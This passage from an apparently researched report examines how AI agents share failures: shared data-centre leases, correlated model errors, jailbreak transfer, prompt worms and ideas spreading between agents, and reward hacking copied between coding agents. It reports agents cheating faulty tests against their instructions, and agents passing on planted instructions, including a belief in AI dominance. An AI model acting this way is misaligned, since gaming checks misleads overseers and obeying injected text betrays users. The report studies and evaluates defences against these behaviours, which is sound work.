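According to the announcements, Anthropic had taken the whole of Colossus 1. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that xAI would continue to run on Colossus 2, a separate supercomputer. Two weeks later, SpaceX published its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. In it, SpaceX wrote that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 and that Anthropic's capacity was spread across both sites (quoted in Willison, 2026). A customer comparing Claude with Grok would have seen no sign of this overlap in either product.

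Even at the second site, the two companies may use separate buildings and power lines, and a fault that interrupted Grok 5's training would not stop an older version from answering users. The two sites may also be only loosely connected. In *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to link Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of network delays and mismatched chips.

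The terms changed several times in six months. In the newsletter *Anthropic and SpaceX*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) traced them through the two companies' filings.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic rents | Price | How either side can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Both companies' announcements | All of Colossus 1, over 220,000 GPUs | Not stated | Not stated |
| 20 May | SpaceX's prospectus | Capacity at both sites | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, less at first | 90 days' notice |
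| 12 June | SpaceX's final prospectus | About 325,000 GPUs across both sites | The same | 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus | Capacity under several agreements, with full delivery expected in December | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, up to $120.5 billion in all | 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another |

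At the October price, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $9.3 billion a quarter. Anthropic's entire computing bill for the second quarter of 2026 was $5.6 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). SpaceX's sites are therefore likely to handle a large part of Claude's workload within months.

Anthropic can also run Claude elsewhere. Forlini lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its main cloud suppliers, and all three also compete with Anthropic, invest in it and buy its models. Anthropic's software distributes work across these clouds and several kinds of chip, which makes the company less dependent on any one of them, but the software can only move work to machines with spare capacity. Axios reported that Anthropic turned to SpaceX because demand had far exceeded its plans and it was short of capacity. If Colossus failed, Claude might keep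 running but be unavailable to many users.

Google has also agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web reports that the lease runs from October 2026 to June 2029. A retailer that keeps Gemini as a backup for Claude may therefore depend on SpaceX for both. Whether one power failure could affect both depends on which data centre Google uses, which SpaceX had not disclosed when the deal became public, according to the technology site tbreak.

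### What a list of suppliers leaves out

These details came out largely because SpaceX and Anthropic both set out in 2026 to sell shares to the public and had to publish prospectuses first. Most companies that supply parts for agents will never publish a prospectus, though some financial firms must register their suppliers with regulators. Even SpaceX's disclosure became less specific after June. Its third-quarter report attributes 34.5% of revenue to a "Customer B", and the public learned that this was Anthropic only when Bloomberg reported it on 29 October, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

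Contracts also change faster than researchers can update their inventories. A careful inventory on 7 May would have listed Claude at Colossus 1 and Grok at Colossus 2, but SpaceX's prospectus would have made it out of date within two weeks. The June terms would have allowed either SpaceX or Anthropic to end their arrangement by early November, but the October terms moved the earliest date to April 2027. SpaceX told the American financial regulator that if Anthropic left, it could easily pass the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. A different set of agents could then depend on the same building, and their developers might not know.

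Anthropic's future suppliers are even less certain. In *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), the same newsletter reports that $213.8 billion of the company's computing arrangements either depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or can be terminated. Anyone mapping where Claude will run in 2028 would have to guess which of these arrangements will go ahead.

Even a complete and current list of shared parts would not show whether the failure of one would stop the agents that use it. In the hiring audit, the effect was certain because one model gave the same recommendation to every company that used it. The effect of a data centre failure depends on how many spare machines the provider has elsewhere and how quickly it can switch to them. The leases therefore can't show whether Colossus contributed to the outages of Claude and Grok on 3 September 2026.

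Shelby recommends that financial firms rate each AI supplier by how easily they could replace it, as well as by how important it is. These ratings would add some of the missing information, but only about the suppliers a firm deals with directly. Shelby also points out that a model can get worse without going offline, for example after its provider changes it. Two companies with that model on their supplier lists would still receive prompt, well-formed answers, and they would see nothing in those lists that gave them a reason to check whether the answers were still right.

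## Experiments on whether different models make the same mistakes

The retailer and the insurer cannot compare their agents' errors, but researchers can ask many models the same questions and count how often models get the same ones wrong. Their results disagree partly because they have used different methods to calculate how many of these joint errors to expect by chance.

### Twenty-seven programs in 1986 and forty-eight in 2026

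In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson described their 1986 test of 27 separately written programs. Students at two American universities each wrote their own version of a simple anti-missile program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The programs then ran on a million further inputs. A program failed if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

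Six of the programs never failed, and most of the others were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault turned up at both universities, so the students had not simply picked up their mistakes from the same teachers.

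For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of those values. This caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, which is also the assumption behind Eckhardt and Lee's theory. They warned that they had tested only one small program, and wrote that backup programs are still useful but less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts.

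Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI agents, using five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 tests. These programs were then run on a million inputs, and more than half of them never failed. But on 429 inputs, two or more programs failed together, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

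Using a different company's product helped only a little. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent product and 55% of pairs from different products. The main cause of these shared failures was a geometry mistake. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

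A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. But none of the programs written by OpenAI's Codex failed, so any one of them would have done better than the average vote. Nobody could have known that beforehand, and another agent might have done best on a different specification.

### Shared data and shared base models

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether shared components lead to shared failures. It measured this by dividing the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently.

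In one experiment, researchers trained simple models on credit and census records to make two or three different predictions about each person. They compared models that all learned from the same records with models that each learned from a separate sample of the same size. Error rates were almost identical, but the models that shared records generally made mistakes about the same people more often, which checking each model's accuracy alone would not have revealed. The effect did not appear in every case, and it faded with larger samples, since two large samples from one population are much alike.

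Sharing a base model had less consistent effects. With text, systems that kept the base model fixed and trained only a final layer shared more failures than systems that retrained the whole model. With photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch shared more failures than those built on a common base model. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the base model's broader training kept the systems from learning the quirks of one photo collection. The experiments used small classifiers, not agents, but the photograph result is a reason to test for shared errors rather than infer them from a shared component.

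### Agreement between models that are both wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Overall agreement would have been a poor measure of shared mistakes, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions, even if they never make the same mistake.

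Their best-known figure, that two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, comes from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard on which 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed 33% of the time. On a leaderboard of 349 models run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the figure was 42%. That is further above chance, because most of those questions had ten options and random choice would have produced only 13% agreement.

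One pair of models on HELM gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Google developed one and a company called Writer developed the other, and the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. A business that used one as a backup for the other would in effect have relied on a single model, despite having two suppliers.

To find out which pairs of models agree most, Kim and colleagues estimated the effect of each shared feature while holding the others constant. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and measured how strongly the models' deviations from human ratings correlated.

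| | HELM | Hugging Face | Résumé ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pair from different companies | 60% agreement | 40% agreement | Correlation of 0.65 |
| Same company | +2.2 points | +6.6 points | +0.02, not statistically significant |
| Same architecture | Not available | +7.6 points | Not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 points | +5.0 points | +0.09 |

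A model one standard deviation above average is more accurate than about five out of six models. On HELM, accuracy matters about six times as much as sharing a company, but on Hugging Face it matters slightly less.

More accurate models may agree on errors partly because the questions they still get wrong are likely to be hard ones with a wrong option that looks right. Mistakes in the official answers would also make accurate models appear to agree on errors, because two models that both answered correctly would be counted as making the same error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for some wrong answers being closer to the truth than others.

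Comparing models with random choice also makes them look too similar, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Two unrelated models that both get the capital of Australia wrong would probably both answer "Sydney" rather than "Darwin". In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou corrected for this. For every pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how likely a model was to choose each wrong answer. The average pair still shared more wrong answers than expected, scoring about 0.14 on a scale where zero is chance and one is complete overlap. Plausible wrong answers therefore don't explain all the agreement, although the remaining excess is much smaller than the gap between 60% and 33%.

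### Forecasts and rough estimates

In forecasting tests, models give probabilities instead of choosing from a list. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as one and no as zero. The errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. By the formula for the variance of an average, averaging the three models' forecasts would cancel errors only about as well as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters.

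Some outcomes may have been in the models' training data, because the questions had closed between 2019 and 2025 and Spiro ran the models in 2025. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probably leaked because all three models were almost certain of the right answer. Excluding these questions raised the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78. The check would miss questions whose outcome only one or two of the models had seen. Such questions would probably make the models look less alike, because one would be right where another was wrong.

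A more serious problem is that the measure counts surprises as errors. If two excellent forecasters give an election upset a 10% chance and it happens, both are off by 0.9, even if neither reasoned badly. Spiro contrasts the models' correlations with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. Better evidence of a common flaw is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. The Metaculus community was also much more accurate on the same questions, though its members could follow the news as they forecast.

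*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) asked 15 fairly small open models for rough estimates of quantities that already have a true value, so unexpected events could not affect the errors. The study collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. The errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.91 if the answers came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models. Thirty answers from one model therefore carried as much information as 1.1 independent answers, and thirty answers with a correlation of 0.59 would carry as much as about 1.7. Models from the same family were not measurably more alike than models from different families.

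The researchers also let copies of a model see each other's answers and revise their own. After three rounds, the answers were 93% less spread out, but their shared error had hardly changed. An observer might have wrongly concluded from the growing consensus that the answers were becoming more accurate.

Other studies have found correlations ranging from almost zero to almost one. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini strayed least from what the tasks required, and their deviations across 62 tasks had a correlation of only 0.12, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. Kim and colleagues found the opposite, that better models are more alike.

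*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.96 and 0.97 between Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models, and 0.99 between the two Geminis. The models estimated how strongly 34 factors in four datasets predicted an outcome. Part of the correlation arose because the models tended to estimate each factor's overall link with the outcome, while the correct answer was its link with all other factors held constant. After the researchers removed this mismatch, the correlations fell for the datasets whose factors overlapped. Developers therefore cannot use a correlation measured on one task to determine how often two models will fail together on another.

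### Seven models and a simulated market

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues studied models that act instead of answering questions. They began with individual trading decisions:

1. Seven models each responded to 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. The researchers averaged five responses to each scenario.
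2. For each model, they estimated how much of its buying and selling the price gap explained. Buying a share worth $120 when it costs $100 pushes the price towards its true value, so they set that part aside.
3. They then compared what was left, such as a habit of following trends, for each of the 21 possible pairs of models.
4. Finally, they tested whether the correlation within a pair depended on the two models' average capability, as measured by general benchmarks, and on whether one company had developed both.

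Pairs of more capable models were significantly more correlated. Capability and a shared company together explained about half of the variation in correlation between pairs, but a shared company alone had no significant effect. The researchers also calculated that averaging such models, however many, could not reduce the variance of the leftover behaviour below about half that of a single model.

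The next experiment was a market with one share, whose true value started at 100, rose to 120 after 33 rounds and dropped to 90 after 66. Some traders were language models, all of one kind in each run, and the rest placed random orders. As models replaced random traders, the average gap between price and true value fell steadily. When all the traders were models, it was about 1.3 with Gemini, 1.7 with Claude Haiku and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet. The differences came mostly from how aggressively each model traded when there was a gap. Similar behavior did no harm here, because the models all tended to move the price toward the true value.

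Next, every trader received the same eight comments in each round. With neutral comments, the models still priced the share better than random traders. In other runs, the comments falsely stated that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high and told traders to use a lower figure. A share worth 120 and trading at 100 then appeared to be worth at most 96, so models that believed the comments sold when they should have bought. When all the traders were models, the pricing error was five to seven times that of a market of random traders. Only 42% of orders from Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, moved the price in the right direction.

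These results come from a single simulated asset, with five runs per condition in the first market experiment and three in the second. They don't show that similarity between the models caused the mispricing. The traders all received the same false instruction, much like the false recall notice in the product catalogue, and a varied group that believed the instruction would have made the same mistake. The researchers also didn't mix models from different companies in one market. The results are therefore better evidence about shared information than about shared models.

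### Whether a second company helps

Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company makes models more alike, while Ross and colleagues found no significant effect and concluded that using more providers "does not address the dominant driver". The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Ross and colleagues list two models from each of four companies and used seven in the trading test, so at most three of the 21 pairs came from the same company. Kim and colleagues had about 2,500 pairs on HELM and 60,000 on Hugging Face. Three pairs are probably too few to reveal an effect as small as the one on HELM, though there was no significant effect even with the 190 pairs in the résumé test.

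The finding about capability is also less certain than it looks. Each of the seven models appears in six of the pairs, so one unusual model could shift much of the data. Tieman and Markou allowed for this by treating the model, rather than the pair, as the unit when they estimated their uncertainty.

In all the studies, models from different companies still shared many errors. If the HELM figures applied to its work, a business that switched its backup to another company's model might see the two models agree in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, down from 62%. Replacing a second copy of the same model with any other model makes a larger difference. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, this lowered the correlation from 0.91 to 0.59.

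Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation shows the same pattern. Twenty employers with the same job description each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If they had all used one model, three-quarters of the applicants would have got no interview. When each used a different model, about 20% got none. If employers had chosen at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the applicants whom every employer rejected may have been unsuitable for the job.

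Tieman and Markou's study suggests a way for developers to look for a backup model that fails on different cases. They collected up to 50 responses from each model to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of responses together, since texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed this way. They then removed the effect of character frequency from the results. The model pairs that differed most by this measure had about half as large an excess of shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks as the most similar pairs. Comparing the meaning of the responses did not help. The relationship is modest, and nobody has yet shown that choosing backups this way makes an agent more reliable.

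Less similar models can also be less accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of identical models. However, none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team made up only of the best model. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, employers using the latest models from five companies hired better applicants than employers using a random mix, even though the latest models were more alike.

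A retailer that knows which model is best therefore has little reason to choose another just for variety. Society may still benefit if some retailers do, because fewer would then make the same mistake on the same day. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem describes a similar conflict between each firm's interest and the firms' collective interest. None of these experiments compared the accuracy businesses would lose by choosing different models with the benefit to everyone else.

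### Traits that pass from one model to another

Models can also become alike because developers often train one model on text written by another, which is cheaper than paying people to write it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that such text can pass on traits that nobody would notice by reading it.

"Subliminal Learning" (Cloud et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which a "teacher" model was instructed to love owls and then wrote sequences of numbers. Anything that was not a plain sequence of numbers was filtered out, and a "student" copy of the same base model was trained on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the data never mentioned owls.

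In a more worrying version of the experiment, the researchers trained the teacher to write insecure code, which is training that also makes some models give harmful answers on other subjects. They then removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output. Students trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful or hostile answers to about 10% of ordinary open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

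The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. The one notable exception was between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which Cloud and colleagues attributed to a shared starting point. They explain the role of the base model with a theorem about a single, very small training step. Adjusting a model's internal numbers to give it one trait also slightly changes its other outputs. If the student starts from the same numbers as the teacher, imitating any of those outputs moves it in a similar direction, and so towards the trait. This doesn't happen when the student starts from different numbers.

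*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) found that the transfer of hidden traits from a teacher model depends on a small number of places in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Leaving those places out of training mostly prevented the transfer, and small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. Hidden traits may therefore often be lost in commercial training, which mixes data from many sources.

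Even so, a shared base model may have an effect that an inventory of running agents would miss. If a company adapted its model using text generated by another company's model with the same base, its model might inherit a flaw even if the company never sent the other a request. Both studies created the traits deliberately, so they show that this can happen but not how often it does.

### How often one attack works on several models

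Attacks test more directly for shared weaknesses, because researchers can develop an attack on one model and try it on others. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed attacks meant to make models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. They developed the attacks on small open models, then tested them on commercial models that they had not used in development.

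| Model | Harmful requests for which at least one attack worked |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 87% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% |
| Claude 1 | 48% |
| GPT-4 | 47% |
| Claude 2 | 2% |

The researchers tried several attacks on each request, so any single attack would have succeeded less often. All five models are now obsolete, and the percentages don't measure how vulnerable current models are. But the gap between the two Claude models shows that two versions from one company can differ far more than models from different companies. The high rate for GPT-3.5 may reflect a weakness passed on through training. Zou and colleagues point out that Vicuna, one of the open models on which they developed the attacks, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT.

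*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. The agents' resistance had little to do with their models' size or capability, so a developer could not count on avoiding a shared weakness by switching to a more capable model.

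## Experiments on instructions and habits that spread between agents

In the transfer experiments, researchers delivered every attack to every model. An attack can also spread without their help if each agent that reads it passes it on. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the customer's question, web pages, messages from other agents and everything else as one stream of text, in which nothing reliably separates instructions from information.

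In a prompt injection, someone puts text where an agent will read it, and the agent follows the text as an instruction. A prompt worm is a prompt injection that also makes each affected agent pass it on. Many agents keep files between sessions, such as notes on unfinished tasks, and their software shows some of these files to the model at the start of each session. An instruction that gets into one of those files can outlast the conversation that delivered it. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, argue that reading such a file can be more dangerous than writing to it. A harmful sentence in a file has no effect until the software shows it to a model that can send messages or change settings.

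### Morris II and the email assistants

In the first demonstration, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built email assistants that stored incoming messages and looked up relevant ones when drafting new mail. They called their worm Morris II, after a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. Affected assistants added private information from their users' mail to the emails they wrote, and about one in five of those emails compromised another assistant. At that rate, an outbreak would grow if each affected assistant sent more than five emails before anyone noticed.

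The researchers used only their own software in a laboratory, to avoid releasing a worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the test mail consisted of 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. The review stresses that Morris II showed such a worm was feasible, and that nobody had observed it on public email systems.

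Cohen, Bitton and Nassi also tested a defence that compares the model's input with its output, since a worm of this type has to copy itself. The defence caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases.

### Worms on software that people already use

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether a planted instruction could spread between copies of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent, rather than between purpose-built assistants. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active copies. The researchers ran several copies on one machine, connected only by a simulated chat channel. A trial counted as a success if the instruction survived a restart, took effect and appeared in the agent's later messages to others. The worm succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, ranging from 40% with the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5.

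The differences between models depended on how the worm arrived. When another agent sent it directly, it succeeded in 96% of trials with MiniMax-M2.5 but only 39% with GLM-5. When it arrived in an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, the rates were 91% and 90%. Of the five models, only Kimi-K2.5 often resisted malicious add-ons, and the worm still succeeded in 53% of its trials. A company that chose GLM-5 because it resisted worms sent by other agents would have lost almost all of that advantage if the worm came through the shared marketplace.

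Zhang and colleagues also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five steps. Worms in add-ons travelled 4.8 steps on average. Those in direct messages averaged 3.0 steps, because each model reworded the instruction and tended to make it vaguer.

In May, Zha and Wang reported worms on three agent frameworks, the software that turns a model into an agent. They withheld the frameworks' names while developers worked on fixes. On each framework, the worm spread through a chain of three agents with no human involvement after the first message. It also spread through a chain that mixed frameworks. Two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time. Zha and Wang did not report how many trials they ran, so their study is better evidence that a worm can cross between frameworks than of how often it would.

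### Ideas that spread by persuasion

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), an August preprint from Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, defines mind viruses as ideas or goals that lead an agent that adopts them to pass them on. The experiments began with teams of six coding agents, and one agent in each team carried the idea from the start. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the belief that AI systems should dominate humans.

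Harmless ideas spread among agents on nearly all the models. The belief in AI dominance spread on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not on GPT-5.4 or two Claude models. Adoption was low when the first agent could reach only one teammate, which had to tell the others.

In another experiment, agents met in pairs and exchanged messages for ten turns. The software then erased the conversation, so an idea could survive only in the agents' files. One of these, the identity file, describes the agent's role, and the software shows it to the model each time the agent starts. The table gives the results for messages that asked agents to take an action, such as leaving an advertisement in a file or deleting a user's files.

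| Where the carrier kept the message | Share of later carriers | Attempts that infected the next agent | Failures caused by the carrier | Failures caused by the next agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file, first agent in the chain | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Identity file, later agents | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Ordinary files only | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The gap between 55% and 17% arose mostly because agents that kept the message only in ordinary files often never mentioned it to the next agent. At these rates, an agent with the message in its identity file would infect roughly one in two agents it met, and an agent with the message only in ordinary files would infect roughly one in six.

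The ideas often changed as they spread. After several steps, a message promoting American dominance had become one about the importance of the servers the agents ran on. Agents passed on the new version just as readily, and a monitor searching for the original message would have missed it.

### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

Bad habits can also spread between agents when nobody has written a message to spread them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that earn a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid fixed the designs and predictions of the 17 experiments in advance. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked, and 16,129 of these ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

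Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. Agents working alone broke this rule 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions left it out.

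Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because a problem that tempted one agent to cheat may also have tempted its teammates. In a fairer test, Vaid planted the records and varied only the number of accepted cheats. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% with the older GPT-4.1.

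Agents also copied cheats that had failed. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that they also learn a method from the record, since the cheat is the only code in view that passes. The habit could carry over to new work. When agents started a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

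Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent per network cheated in every round, and the submissions carried no labels. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while other agents cheated 2% of the time. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. These results show that cheating can spread between neighbours, but two problems with opposite results give little idea of how often it would.

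In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta and Duke University trained small open models with a grading program that was easy to fool, and the models learned to fool it. The researchers then gave 14 other models code from two of these cheats to use as a reference. With ten examples from the more influential of the two, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 85% of tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 77% and GPT-5.5 on less than 1%.

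On hard tasks, the cheating sometimes continued through a chain of agents after the agent that started it had left. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, cheating became more common at later steps, as the code accumulated more persuasive comments justifying it.

### What the model and the software each contribute

All five 2026 studies compared models, and most also varied the software or the setting while keeping the model the same.

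| Study | Different models, same set-up | Same model, different set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 40% to 84% across five models | MiniMax-M2.5: 91% on OpenClaw, 57% on another framework |
| Zha and Wang | 100% for both models | Spread on all three frameworks, without rates |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | None with Claude Sonnet 4.6; GPT-5.4 about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 | Almost none after a warning in the identity file |
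| Vaid | Accepted cheat in view: 0 of 84 with Claude Opus 5.5, nearly all with GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna: 96% with an accepted cheat, 68% after an audit reversed the acceptance |
| Hu and colleagues | 0% to 85% across 14 models | GPT-5.5: under 1% on first attempts, 25% when it retried failed tasks |

The model and the design of the software both affect the spread. Zha and Wang attribute it mainly to the software, but both models they tested always complied, so their experiment could not have revealed a difference between models. Zhang and colleagues provide the only measured comparison between frameworks, and it favours Hermes Agent, which scans add-ons and loads their full text only when the agent needs it. However, the researchers had to adapt their worm to Hermes and ran only 60 trials there, all with MiniMax-M2.5, so the result doesn't show whether Hermes would protect agents on other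 models equally well.

None of the studies systematically tested whether messages pass more easily between agents on the same model than between agents on different models. Hu and colleagues come closest. One of their cheating agents was a retrained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and the ordinary version of that model copied its cheat on less than 1% of tasks, far less often than Claude or Gemini did. Small models may have lacked the skill to copy the cheat, but the result still differs from the experiments on hidden traits, in which a shared base model was almost essential. In those experiments, the student was trained on the teacher's output, whereas the agents here only read the cheating agent's output.

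A shared model can still help an outbreak by making many agents susceptible to the same text. Suppose each affected agent reaches five others, and a worm works on 84% of agents running on MiniMax-M2.5 but none running on other models. The outbreak can grow only if more than about 24% of all agents run on MiniMax-M2.5. Using a variety of models would protect agents much less against the malicious add-ons, which worked on most agents regardless of model.

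Developers also can't rely on one company's models to resist copying. In Vaid's experiments, OpenAI's models copied cheats and the one Claude model never did. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, an earlier Claude model copied far more often than GPT-5.5. The experiments used different model versions and tasks, and either difference could explain the reversal.

### Which defences worked

Written warnings gave conflicting results. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph about self-spreading ideas to the agents' identity files, and the spread stopped almost completely, even when the researchers tried to develop new messages to overcome the warning. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the agent carrying the idea to remove it from its own file. Zhang and colleagues tried three increasingly specific sets of warnings drawn from the OpenClaw community, which reduced the worm's success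 rate from 65% to 55%, 53% and 37%, respectively.

The two studies used different models and attacks, so the wording of the warnings may not explain the gap. On OpenClaw, the warning and the planted instruction often ended up in the same file. The model gave them equal authority and tended to follow whichever gave more specific directions.

Limits outside the model were more reliable, but only if they covered the right step. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the commands agents could run, the worm could no longer carry out its task, but it still appeared in agents' later messages in 70% of trials, compared with 76% without the restriction. Putting all the agent's tools in a sandbox, a sealed environment whose changes disappear when the session ends, stopped the worm completely. The researchers found 82 readable OpenClaw settings files on GitHub, and none had the sandbox switched on. People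 who publish their settings may not be typical users, but OpenClaw leaves the sandbox off by default.

Zha and Wang's defence tracks text that comes from outside and keeps it from returning to the model while the agent can take risky actions. It blocked every worm they had demonstrated, but they tested it on only one framework and have not yet published how much it slows agents down.

Warnings against cheating worked best when they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied a cheat that the record had already marked as accepted. In the 256-agent networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% when honest agents posted warnings and 30% when they stayed silent.

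Hu and colleagues had separate agents check code before its release. These reviewers blocked most cheats, but even the best rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers also let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the flawed grading program. A company that adds a reviewer should therefore probably hide the grading program's result from it.

### What test networks cannot show about real deployments

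Many of the test agents had an empty workspace and little to do except talk to each other. In the pairwise chains tested by Papadopoulos and colleagues, giving agents coding tasks reduced the spread, mostly because agents carrying the message focused on the work and did not pass it on. Agents were also more suspicious when the software described the channel as a social network. The researchers then built a mock social network with unrelated posts, and their usual methods failed to produce a message that spread there. Only a version that relied partly on conventional malware had moderate success, on Gemini 3 Flash.

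Real deployments also have safeguards that the tests left out. People reading a chat channel may notice a strange request, and messaging services may shorten or filter messages. OpenAI's filters kept Hu and colleagues from including GPT-5.5 in one of their experiments. But the tests were short and covered few attacks, so they could miss a message that spreads slowly or one that an attacker had spent months improving.

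Zhang and colleagues projected that infections would level off at about 95% of 40,000 OpenClaw agents, even if all of them ran on Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model. They assumed that each agent met five others per cycle and that operators repaired 5% of infected agents per cycle. If operators repaired half of them instead, infections would level off at between 37% and 58%, depending on the model. If each agent also met only one other per cycle, the worm would die out. The five contacts are an assumption, and none of these studies measured how often one company's agents read what another company's agents write.

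## What outage records show

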